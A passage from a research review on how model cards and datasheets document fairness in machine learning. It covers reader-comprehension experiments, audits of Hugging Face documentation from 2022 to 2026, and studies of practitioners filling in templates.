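No equivalent experiment exists for model cards, but studies have examined how well people understand them. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts and then twenty analysts who used machine-learning models at work without formal training in the subject. The analysts first read a real Hugging Face card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative in tone. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did, and one mistook the name of the training dataset for the name of the model. Three of those who answered correctly said they were unsure.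 An analyst who does not know what a model does is unlikely to be able to judge whether it works equally well for everyone.

The researchers then showed the same analysts an interactive card they had designed. It described the model in plainer language and let readers type in sentences to see the model's results. It also broke down performance on text mentioning race, gender and other legally protected characteristics, with a warning where there were few examples. Eighteen of the twenty found this version easier to read and understand. But everyone saw the ordinary card first and then got a demonstration of the new one, so practice or the demonstration may explain some of the improvement.

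The interactive card did less to prompt thought about ethics. Only four analysts thought its ethically challenging example sentences could start a discussion. One asked how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another had thought "bias" was a technical term related to overfitting, where a model follows its training examples too closely, and had not connected it with discrimination. Some readers did respond as the designers hoped. One analyst said the protected categories "made me curious", and one expert thought the model did well for a certain group until they noticed how few examples the figure was based on.

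Shorter documents seem to help readers. In *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public each wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full impact assessment report and others from a card summarising the system's risks and benefits. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment in which non-experts found a long model card harder to understand than a short one, though the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A good email is reasonable evidence that its writer understood the system, but it does not show that the writer would have spotted an unfair one.

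People also think about ethics while writing a card, without necessarily recording their thoughts. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024), in *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, asked eight developers to fill in a card for an imagined system that scored either loan or university applicants. One wrote that the lender should treat the score as only one consideration in a human's decision. But the developers made most of their ethical remarks aloud, and they appear to have been selective about which ones they put in the card. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had given everyone a summary of ethical principles beforehand, so the results cannot show how much of the reflection was due to the card.

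### When more information makes readers less critical

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether extra information is at worst useless, as designers of documentation tend to assume. They used a deliberately indefensible model, which predicted that Black men graduating from law school would fail the bar exam and that all other graduates would pass. The model was right 93.7 percent of the time because most candidates in the data passed. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

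The researchers randomly divided 83 members of the public into three groups and showed each person the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about who made the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. Everything they saw was accurate, but none of the additions helped anyone judge whether the model was fair.

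People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups, and they accepted more of its mistakes. They rated it more trustworthy than the group with the least information did. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people commented on problems with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group worked out the complete rule.

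These were lay readers looking at explanations of individual predictions, and engineers reading a model card may be harder to persuade. But model cards usually include the size of the dataset and an overall accuracy figure, which are easy to supply. A card that included these but left out the results by group might make a discriminatory model seem more acceptable than it would with no card.

Information about the bias itself seems to have a different effect. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts decided parole cases both on their own and with help from an AI and a chart of its overall bias. The explanations made decisions fairer, as the title reports. The chart showed people the disparity while they were deciding, whereas the reader of a model card has to find the relevant row and remember it later.

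### Do better cards attract more users?

The largest experiment with actual model cards measured their effect on downloads. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next week, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

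Downloads can change for reasons unrelated to documentation, so the researchers also followed 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the untouched models from the change in the newly documented ones. For example, if downloads rose by 10 percent for the documented models and 4 percent for the others, the estimated effect of the cards would be 6 percentage points.

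In the first batch, downloads of the documented models rose by 2.2 percent, almost the same as the 2.4 percent for the comparison models. In the second batch, downloads of the documented models rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the comparison models showed no significant change. The 16 models in the second batch therefore account for nearly all of the apparent benefit.

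Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. They also acknowledge that the sample was small and call for larger, randomised studies. A detailed card may bring a model more users, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

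Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that the cards had made anything fairer. A card that reports high error rates for some group should put off teams that serve that group, so for some models a successful card would reduce downloads. More downloads of a model that works badly for some people may also expose more of them to it. The experiment also compared detailed cards with almost nothing, so it cannot separate the effect of fairness information from that of clear installation instructions. To do that, researchers would have to give some readers a card with results by group and others the same card without those results, and see which model each reader chose.

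### Why there is so little to go on

Experiments are rare in research on responsible AI, the industry's name for its work on fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two were controlled experiments, and documentation is a small part of the field the review covers. The review excluded studies without industry practitioners, so it would not include experiments on the general public.

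In an interview, an engineer may sincerely credit a model card for a change that the team would have made anyway because of a customer's complaint. Controlled experiments are harder to arrange inside companies because a researcher would need many comparable projects, permission to withhold documentation from some of them, and access to the results by group.

No study appears to have measured the gap in a deployed system's error rates before and after its makers or buyers received a datasheet or model card. Jigsaw's toxicity model did improve, but its developers had learned of the fault from users. The nearest evidence is on outside testing. Crisan and colleagues cite research showing that public audits reduced bias at the targeted companies compared with others. Those audits put outside pressure on the companies by publishing the error rates of named products. A model card that a company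 writes itself may never create such pressure.

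## How many models and datasets are documented, and what do the documents say about fairness?

Nearly every popular public model now has a model card, but few cards give specific information about how well the model works for different groups of people. In January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card. Only 183 had documentation containing any word from a list of bias-related terms, and some of those matches probably had nothing to do with fairness.

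Most audits look at Hugging Face because it is large and public and labels every model's README a "model card", regardless of its content. Anyone can upload a model, from a large company to a student. Auditors have checked whether a card exists, how much of the template its author filled in, and whether it contains anything about fairness.

### 2022: fewer than half of models had a card

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, checked all 55,280 models and 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face as of 4 July 2022. They found non-empty cards for 21,902 models (40 percent) and 1,925 datasets (28 percent).

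They then read a random sample of 378 model cards. Nearly all had a section of basic details, 58 percent had a heading for training data, and 52 percent had one for intended use. In more than half of the cards with either heading, the section under it was empty. Only 0.3 percent, or one card, had a section on ethical considerations.

The count of one card in 378 probably understates how many authors wrote about bias, because an author could mention it under another heading. Three months later, Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 cards on the same site by keyword and found a limitations section in 17.4 percent of them. Of the site's 74,970 models, 42.8 percent had cards (the paper reports 44.2 percent, but its counts give the lower figure), so about 7.5 percent of all models had a card with a limitations section.

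Many of those sections had little to do with fairness. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic and found that 30 percent of the sections covered problems with the data, such as biased or narrow training examples. Another 27 percent covered limits of the model, such as bias inherited from an earlier model or just the longest text it could accept. Evaluation sections were rarer than limitations sections and tended to give one result for the whole test set, so a buyer like the housing office would see only the overall error rate.

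Model cards cover a larger share of downloads than of models. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of all downloads. Among the cards for the 100 most popular models, 39 percent had a limitations section.

### Calling a README a model card

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested whether Hugging Face's promotion of model cards had changed what people wrote. They compared 132 documents from four sources:

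- 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models;
- 24 from GitHub projects whose developers had chosen to write a model card;
- 28 that companies had published for their own models;
- 30 ordinary GitHub READMEs for models, none of which mentioned model cards.

The researchers turned Mitchell and colleagues' template into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document described situations where people should not use the model. On average, the Hugging Face cards were no more informative than the ordinary READMEs. Hugging Face had provided guidance and training materials, but most uploaders do not seem to have followed them. At least four of the 50 cards existed only because Hugging Face staff had written them for the models' creators.

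Of the 132 documents, 35 percent discussed bias or ethics. Nearly all of these came from the companies and the GitHub volunteers, and only one was among the 50 Hugging Face cards. Fewer than 10 percent of all the documents described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10 percent gave a measurement to support their discussion of ethics.

The company cards are weak evidence that companies document their models well, because they came from web searches for the phrase "model card" along with company names. A company that had never published a card could not enter the sample. The GitHub volunteers were also self-selected, and developers who go looking for a documentation template may be the kind who would have written careful documentation anyway.

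A card could also be marked "yes" for discussing ethics but offer little reassurance about bias. The ethics section of one company's card explained that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. But a model can pick up on postcodes or first names that correlate with race, and developers without demographic labels cannot check whether error rates differ between groups.

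Bhat and colleagues knew that their questions could not separate good answers from poor ones. They first tried to judge quality, but the raters disagreed too often, so they recorded only whether the information was there. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024), had related trouble when they scored the documentation of 25 machine-learning datasets against principles from archives and libraries. Some terms meant different things in the two fields, and raters had much room for interpretation. Recording whether something is present is easier to do reliably, which is probably why most audits do it.

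### Datasets

Datasets were less well documented than models. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 (58 percent) had a README file, but 6,578 of the files were empty, so only 31 percent of the datasets had any documentation.

Popular datasets again had more complete cards. Among the 100 most-downloaded datasets with cards, 86 percent had something in all five main sections of Hugging Face's template, compared with 8 percent of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Creators are supposed to discuss bias, social impact and other limitations in one of those sections, "Considerations for Using the Data", but it made up only 2.1 percent of the text in the top 100 cards. A card can therefore have text in all five sections and contain almost nothing about fairness.

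Creators who used the section sometimes included information that dataset users could act on. According to the card for one speech dataset, women were usually fewer than half of the speakers, and their share varied by language. Someone building a speech recogniser would then know to test it separately on women's voices or look for more recordings of women.

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found much the same imbalance in a random sample of 321 dataset cards in 2022. About two-thirds of the sections describing a dataset and its structure had some content, but only 9 percent of the sections on considerations for use did. Twelve percent of the cards gave information about who had labelled the data. Without that information, it is hard to tell whose judgement the labels reflect, which was the main worry of Miceli and colleagues.

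Hugging Face is not unusual in this. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked 25 popular datasets on each of four sites: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They first presented the work in 2023, so it describes roughly the same period as the other dataset audits. They read only each dataset's download page, reasonably assuming that this is what most users see.

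Of the 100 pages, 95 described tasks for which people had already used the dataset, but only two described uses to avoid. Three of the 25 Hugging Face pages mentioned bias or potentially harmful content, and none of the 75 pages on the other sites did. None of the 100 included an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it or indicated whether one had been done. In Boyd's experiment, one engineer began to feel uncomfortable about using the photographs after reading that no such analysis had been done.

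The information people filled in depended partly on what each site asked for. All 50 pages on OpenML and the Irvine repository gave the terms of use, compared with 12 of the 25 on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues conclude that the organisations running these sites could do a lot to improve documentation.

### 2023: the same warnings, copied

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) found in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* that 1,869 of the 2,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card by December 2023. They searched these cards and several hundred documents from GitHub for words related to ethics.

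The search matched 656 of the Hugging Face cards, but the researchers checked 243 of the matches by hand and found that 88 were false positives. The word "private", for example, often meant only that a dataset had not been released. If the rest of the matches were similar, about 420 cards had real content on ethics, or 22 percent of the 1,869.

Much of this content was identical from card to card. The researchers grouped near-identical passages and kept one document from each group, which left 265 documents after further checks. Even among these, 21 used the same sentence about research on bias in language models.

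The possibility of biased output came up in 36 percent of the 265 documents. The researchers had already selected these documents for their ethical content, so the figure can't be applied to popular models in general. About 38 percent of the mentions named no particular group or kind of bias. Gender came up in 22 percent, race in 10 percent and disability in fewer than 2 percent.

Copying a warning can be reasonable, because developers often make a new model by training an existing one a little further (fine-tuning), and the new model may well inherit the old one's biases. But fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves, so a copied warning doesn't replace a new test. Some developers did more than copy a warning. The card for a model that detects toxic comments had a table of its performance on different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities, and another card included code showing that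 the model completed sentences differently for men and women. Either could help a developer choose a model, whereas "may be biased" applies to practically every model on the site.

### 2025 and 2026: nearly all popular models have a card

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted 498 cards for the 500 most-downloaded models, using data from 11 January 2026. They found fields specifically about safety for 376 of the models, or 75 percent, and complained that developers often relied on general disclaimers without reporting any tests or observed failures.

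The figure of 183 models with a bias-related word calls for some caution because it comes from a keyword search that could count irrelevant cards. The search's second most common category was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, with 256 models, or about half of the most popular cards. Many of these cards probably don't discuss weapons, since the category's keywords included any word beginning with "capabilit", which would match a mention of a model's reasoning capabilities.

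The list for bias has similar problems. It includes the word "bias" on its own, which engineers also use for a kind of adjustable number in a neural network, and any word beginning with "amplif". It leaves out "fairness" and "gender", so the search could miss a card with a table of error rates for men and women. The actual number of popular models with some discussion of bias could be higher or lower than 183, and the number with results by group is very likely much lower.

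The number of keywords in a card depended more on who developed the model than on how popular it was. Cards from Meta and Google had more of the keywords than cards for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that made up 19 percent of the top 500. Within the top 500, the number of downloads barely predicted how many keywords a card contained. This suggests that each company has its own documentation habits and that user demand has done little to change them.

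In a smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) looked at 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that a higher share, roughly 60 percent, included something about bias and fairness, though it was often superficial. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. The researchers wanted a range of model types and sizes and do not describe a random sample, so the 60 percent may not hold for the whole site. They also counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model, so anyone comparing two cards would first have to work out which sections correspond.

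Even cards with a good reputation had gaps. *Model Cards Revisited* compared ten cards with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Five cards came from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025, and earlier auditors had praised the other five. All ten explained something about the quality of the data, the training or the results. Four of the five praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, compared with two of the five trending cards. The study lists fairness among the subjects that developers tended to overlook.

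### Longer cards and machine-readable records

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models on Hugging Face, using data from 28 February 2026 on 66,909 models. The median model card was 451 words long for the top tenth of models by downloads, against 234 words for the bottom four-fifths. Popular models also had more code examples and links to papers.

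This is compatible with the finding that popularity hardly mattered in the top 500, because the two studies measured different things. Chae and colleagues compared very popular models with slightly less popular ones and counted only words connected with risk. Wu and colleagues counted all words, and their comparison included obscure models. A well-known model may have a long card because its developers explain how to install it.

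Wu and colleagues did not measure content about bias, but they read 18 of the popular cards and found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. These 18 cards had a median length of over 1,000 words, more than twice the median for popular models in general, so they were probably better than average. The study cannot show that longer cards attract users, since developers may write more for a model they expect to succeed. Liang and colleagues therefore added cards to models and tracked downloads, but the effect they found was very uncertain.

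*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tried to measure documentation automatically. It used an existing program to generate an AI bill of materials for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models, nearly all of those with more than 100 downloads. An AI bill of materials is a structured file that lists what went into a model and what is known about it, so that software can check it. Limitations appeared in 16.7 percent of the files, an assessment of safety risks in 9.8 percent, and ethical considerations and intended use in none.

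The zeros are almost certainly due to a fault in the program. Every audit in which people read the cards has found some with a section on intended use, and Wu and colleagues mention a well-known example, the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The program apparently did not copy such sections into the matching fields. It recorded a description for nearly every model, but only 211 of the descriptions, or 0.2 percent, had any meaningful content.

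This problem could affect more than the statistics if buyers start to rely on files like these. Their software could report that there is nothing on ethics even when a developer has published careful results by group.

### Comparing the audits

| Study | Data from | Sample | Share with a document | Share with bias or limitation content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, models | July 2022 | 55,280 models; 378 cards read | 40% | 0.3% of cards read had an ethics section |
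| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, datasets | July 2022 | 6,758 datasets; 321 cards read | 28% | 9% of sections on considerations for use had content |
| Bhat and colleagues | 2022 | 132 documents | Not measured | 35% discussed bias or ethics; under 10% gave measurements |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 models | 43% | 17% of cards had a limitations section |
| Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | 24,065 datasets | 31% | 2% of the text in the top 100 cards |
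| Rondina and colleagues | 2023 or earlier | 100 popular datasets | Not measured | 3% mentioned bias or harmful content |
| Gao and colleagues | December 2023 | 2,000 popular models | 93% | About 22% of cards had content on ethics (estimate) |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Late 2025 | 100 model cards | Not measured | About 60% mentioned bias or fairness |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded models | 99.6% | 37% had a bias-related keyword |
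| Wu and colleagues | February 2026 | 66,909 models | Not reported | Not measured; 12 of 18 cards read had content on use or risk |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models | Not measured | 17% of generated files listed limitations |

The studies counted different things, so the change in the last column from 0.3 percent in 2022 to 60 percent in 2025 does not show that fairness content increased. For example, if a card's only relevant sentence were "This model may show bias," Bhat and colleagues would record a discussion of bias but no measurement. Chae and colleagues' keyword search would count the card, and Mamirov and colleagues would presumably classify the subject as merely mentioned. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues would probably not count the sentence as an ethics section unless it had a suitable heading.

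The samples also differ. Whole-site counts include huge numbers of models that almost nobody uses, and these usually have poor documentation or none. A study of the top 500 leaves them out. Some percentages are shares of all models, while others are shares of model cards or of words.

There is fairly good evidence that more models have cards, at least among popular ones. The share with cards was 93 percent for the top 2,000 models in 2023 and nearly 100 percent for the top 500 in 2026, although the top 500 would probably have had a higher rate in 2023 too. There is no comparable evidence that the fairness content has improved, because nobody seems to have assessed similar samples of cards twice using the same questions. Liang and colleagues did track cards over time, up to October 2022, and found that the share with a limitations section was falling. The number of models on the site was doubling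 about every 22 weeks, so new uploads with sparse cards may have outweighed any improvement by established developers.

### System cards from the largest companies

The largest AI companies describe their newest models mainly in system cards and technical reports on their own websites. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed these documents for five models from late 2025 or shortly before. By their account, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gave most space to safety tests, including those for biological risks, cybersecurity risks and deception. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 went into most detail on the risks of letting a model act on its own, on alignment and on the model's welfare. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 focused on what the model refuses to do and how well it resists manipulation. Google's report on Gemini 3 covered training data and safety evaluations, and Meta's on Llama 4 covered environmental impact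 and safeguards.

The review does not list bias between groups as a main subject of any of its five documents, but the companies may still have covered it, since the review lists only what stood out. No audit appears to have measured what share of these documents concerns bias. As a rough guide, one of Anthropic's 2026 cards has about six pages on "bias and integrity", not all of which concern bias between groups. Six pages would be 3 percent of a 200-page document.

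The fairness tests in system cards also tend to differ from those that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. The one test that Mamirov and colleagues name in their checklist is BBQ, a set of questions that shows whether a language model relies on stereotypes when it lacks the information to answer. A model could do well on BBQ and still give worse medical advice to people who write in non-standard English. To detect this, the company would have to compare the quality of the model's answers for different groups of users.

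Mamirov and colleagues propose a 100-point scoring system for such documents that reflects the same priorities. It assigns three points to fairness and bias evaluations, four each to deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and five to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI companies on how much information they make public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The average can change when an edition covers different companies or uses stricter criteria, so the drop does not necessarily mean that each company became more secretive. Still, there is little sign of lasting progress over the two years.

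Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports for the index scored considerably higher than those that did not, so a score partly measures a company's effort in taking part.

Scores also depend heavily on who assigns them. Anthropic and Meta scored in the middle of the index, but each got about 80 percent from Mamirov and colleagues, who used language models to find and grade public documents. Readers can learn little about fairness from either source's overall scores, because most of the points are for other subjects.

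### What public documents leave out

All of these audits cover documents that somebody chose to publish, and most cover a site where companies are a minority. Wu and colleagues sorted about 60,000 of the models they studied by owner. Companies had uploaded 16 percent, and two-thirds came from accounts with no badge identifying them as a company, university or other kind of organisation. The researchers had already removed models with fewer than two likes, so the share from individuals on the whole site may well be higher.

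Many of the uploads are versions of existing models. Nearly a third of the less-liked models in the study were quantized, or compressed to run on cheaper hardware. If a quantized model has no card, users might still find what they need on the original model's card. Similarly, a third of the documents Bhat and colleagues studied linked to a paper without summarising its main points, and the researchers did not count what was in the paper. So a model may have been tested for fairness even if its card has no fairness section.

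A student who shares a model for fun has little reason to test it on different groups, and it isn't obvious that anyone is worse off without the test. A missing card matters more for a model that screens job applicants or loan requests, but the companies that build such models often keep both the models and their documentation private. The supplier of the housing office's speech recogniser might give its customers a detailed card under a confidentiality agreement, or it might have no card at all. In either case, the supplier would be missing from every row of the table.

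Internal documents may be more candid than public ones, but they could also be worse, because nobody outside the company will notice if they are blank. Researchers can find out which is true only by getting access to companies and talking to the people who are supposed to write the documents.

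## What goes wrong when a team sits down to fill one in?

People who fill in a datasheet tend to answer briefly and with their own needs in mind, and they often do not notice which questions concern fairness. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied this most closely in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. In the summer of 2020, they interviewed 14 practitioners from four teams at one large technology company, then sent each a 15-page document with all 51 questions then in the datasheet. The practitioners answered for a dataset they had recently worked with, and the researchers interviewed them again about two weeks after the first interview.

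Two of the 14 did not fill in the form as instructed, and two who shared a dataset gave nearly identical answers, which left 11 datasheets to analyse. Only one was detailed throughout. The person who wrote it spent five to six hours on the exercise, one or two of them on the answers and the rest on a separate part of the form about where the team already kept each piece of information. Other people took 30 minutes to three hours.

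Heger and colleagues stress that this was an exercise to get people thinking, not an evaluation of datasheets. Gebru and colleagues wanted teams to adapt the questions and read them before collecting data. These practitioners got the complete list, with no guidance on timing, for data that already existed. They were also unpaid, and some probably gave the task less time than they would real work. So the way the exercise was run may explain some of the thin answers. But a team that downloads the template a week before release and works through it from the top would be in much the same position.

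### Fairness questions that people did not recognise

The researchers had given everyone a well-executed datasheet for a dataset about gender-inclusive language as an example to imitate, but the practitioners still did not connect the questions with responsible AI until an interviewer raised it. Some needed more than one prompt. Even one who had trained to be their team's contact on the subject listed several other benefits of documentation first.

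Practitioners had the most trouble with the questions about uses. Five people answered some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks their dataset should not be used for. Others mentioned only uses that policy or regulation already prohibited, such as targeting advertisements at individuals. One practitioner found the question about unfair treatment "too broad", and another objected that they "cannot predict the future". A third, annoyed by the question about effects on the people in the data, argued that any data could do harm if someone abused it, so a dataset's creator should document only the approved uses.

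Most of the group wanted documentation mainly to find out whether the company's privacy rules allowed them to use a dataset. It seemed less essential to them to know whether they should use it, or what might go wrong if they did. A datasheet written for that purpose for the speech recogniser would confirm that the company may train on its recorded calls, but might leave out how few of the callers were second-language speakers.

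IBM researchers had met the same problem a year earlier. In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) asked nine IBM developers to write FactSheets, starting from a sample with 39 questions. Most of the developers assumed that bias was not an issue for their model and wrote that the question did not apply, even in cases where further questioning showed that bias could be an issue. The researchers suspect that developers who know about bias metrics may just state that the data contain no protected characteristics, without looking for other columns that correlate with them.

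Shortening the form did not solve this. Six of the nine developers came back for one-hour sessions with a list of only ten questions. They appreciated the shorter list but still found it difficult and time-consuming. The cuts also removed much of the content on fairness. Three questions in the long version mentioned bias, but the short version included "Bias" only as one word in a bracketed list of possible metrics.

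Both studies above took place inside a single large company, but Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners from AI platform companies, large technology corporations and consulting firms in 11 countries. They group the difficulties by why teams document, how they do it (the tools and routines), and what they write. Nine of the 24 had used public templates such as model cards. Several interviewees said the hardest questions were about later effects and misuse, because they could not list dangers they had not thought of. A policy manager at a large company said teams had great trouble seeing why a model card's questions were relevant to them. All 24 already worked on documentation, so an average team may well find it harder.

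The confusion has persisted since these early studies. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about fairness requirements, the conditions that a system must meet to count as fair. Some initially confused fairness with accuracy, and teams documented the requirements inconsistently. The paper quotes an example from earlier research, in which a loan system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". Someone writing a model card for that system could not tell from this requirement which error rate to report. It is also an odd requirement for a lender, which has to consider whether applicants can repay.

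### What counts as a dataset?

Datasheets suit static datasets, which rarely change once finished. Heger and colleagues tried to recruit people who worked with such data, but ten of the 14 participants chose to document streaming data, which keep arriving. When asked about the period of collection, one practitioner said, "We started collecting the data when the company was founded," and the company was still collecting it. For the number of items, one answer was "> 2 billion" and another was that it varied with traffic.

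A vague total does little harm, but the breakdown by group can also go out of date. Suppose second-language speakers grow from 10 to 20 percent of the callers to a help line. If the error rates stay at 14 percent for them and 4 percent for native speakers, as in the earlier example, the overall error rate rises from 5 to 6 percent without any change to the model. A datasheet for streaming data therefore needs a date beside each figure and a plan for updating it.

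Other practitioners were unsure what counted as their dataset. Four had combined two or more existing datasets. One researcher, whose data came in two related parts, admitted to describing both parts in some answers and only one in others. Another person filled in a single form for several datasets, unsure whether "dataset" meant a kind of data or a particular file. At least five did not know whether to describe their current data or the older data it came from.

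These uncertainties matter for fairness because combining datasets can change who is in them. If a shop matches its purchase records to a customer survey and keeps only the matches, it drops everyone who didn't answer the survey. People in the two sources may also have agreed to different uses of their data. A datasheet for the combined file would have to cover the history of both sources and the effect of matching them, but none of the 51 questions in the exercise came with instructions for doing this.

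A related problem was that practitioners whose datasets came from the web often relied on another team, or on strangers, to have collected them properly, so they knew little about consent. The reaction to an honest "no" in Boyd's experiment suggests that an answer of "unknown" would still be worth writing down.

### Writing for someone who was not there

The practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study mostly wrote for themselves. When asked why the dataset existed, one just named the model it was meant to train. Another, asked to describe the labels, said only that the comments had labels. Many used terms and tool names without explaining them, and they tended to answer the first half of a question but skip the follow-up request for details. One admitted that their team had never thought of documenting data so that outsiders could understand it without asking.

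Many of the scientists preferred to treat their scripts, the programs that fetch and clean the data, as the documentation. They had good reasons, since a script records what happened to the data, while a separate document soon goes out of date. But a script leaves out most of what a datasheet is meant to record. For example, a line of code that deletes incomplete records does not show that most of them belonged to older customers, or whether anyone considered this before deleting them.

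Several of Chang and Custis's interviewees were unsure how much to write, because too much detail produced a wall of text nobody would read and too little meant they had not really examined the model's limits. Some said they were unsure because they didn't know who their readers were or what those readers needed. Engineers also struggled to explain their work to people outside the field and to switch between writing code and writing prose. One said, "If I'm in a coding mode, I lose my language ability."

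Hind and colleagues found two settings in which writers did know their readers. A personnel department updated its staff retention and salary models every year, and representatives of particular business units and regions reviewed them. In financial services, separate teams wrote around 100 pages of documentation for regulators whose criteria they knew.

IBM later proposed that every team begin by asking its readers what they need. In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) followed a healthcare AI organisation for three months while it tried this on four models. A data scientist on the first model skipped the conversations to save time and worked from an example on IBM's website. The team then realised that "a lot of this stuff isn't right" and rewrote much of the document. After that, the other writers spoke to readers first. Ten readers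 of the two finished FactSheets rated them highly, and nine thought them better than the documentation they had before. All three researchers worked for IBM, which devised the method, but the account of the failed shortcut is convincing.

Consulting readers did less for fairness. One of the 25 fields in the template for the first model was for bias and fairness. When the researchers asked what was still missing, three of the ten readers wanted more on how the model compared with competing products, and one, a researcher, wanted a definition of bias. The readers included a product manager, a consultant and people who dealt with customers, but nobody took part as a patient. If a team doesn't consult the people its model might treat unfairly, the template is unlikely to cover their questions.

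### The answers are spread among several people

Different people handle a dataset at different stages. At the company Heger and colleagues studied, software engineers typically worked near the point of collection, while data scientists worked with data that was ready for a model. The data scientists often could not answer questions about how and when the data was collected, or from whom. The engineers had trouble with questions about labelling and preprocessing, and one was unsure whether theirs was a machine-learning dataset. Judging whether a dataset suits a particular use requires knowing both who is missing from it and what the model will do, and different teams may hold those facts.

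Colleagues could have supplied many of the missing answers, but participants rarely asked them. Instead, they left the box blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one of the 14 sought help, and only to confirm an answer. Another did not know whether finding out was part of the job. People might have asked more in a real project with a named owner for the document, so the artificial setting could have exaggerated this finding.

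The longer a team waits to fill one in, the harder it is to find the information. For one of IBM's early FactSheets, the writers wanted to know how a data scientist had altered a training table of 1,000 rows and 25 columns. The data scientist still worked there, but reconstructing the steps took several hours over two days, until someone found the right file. Chang and Custis heard that large organisations often lost what they knew about a model when its owner changed teams or left, sometimes within months. Consultants had to get the facts from clients, who did not always have them.

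In the healthcare study, each writer reported spending between 6 and 24 hours per model, including meetings. The two people documenting the first model spent 39 hours in total, and the three documenting the second spent 33. One writer said she spent much of her time reading old documents to find which ones held the information she needed. These totals, which exclude the readers' time, are far above the 40 minutes per card in Liang and colleagues' download experiment. By comparison, the half-hour datasheets in Heger and colleagues' study look very hurried.

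### When nobody has recorded the groups

A team with plenty of time and helpful colleagues may still be unable to fill in a model card's results by group because it does not know which group each person belongs to. The speech company could calculate its 14 percent figure only because somebody had labelled 10,000 calls by the caller's language background. Practitioners have complained about missing labels for years. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues surveyed 267 of them for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), and a majority said that tools for checking fairness without individuals' demographic details would be at least very useful.

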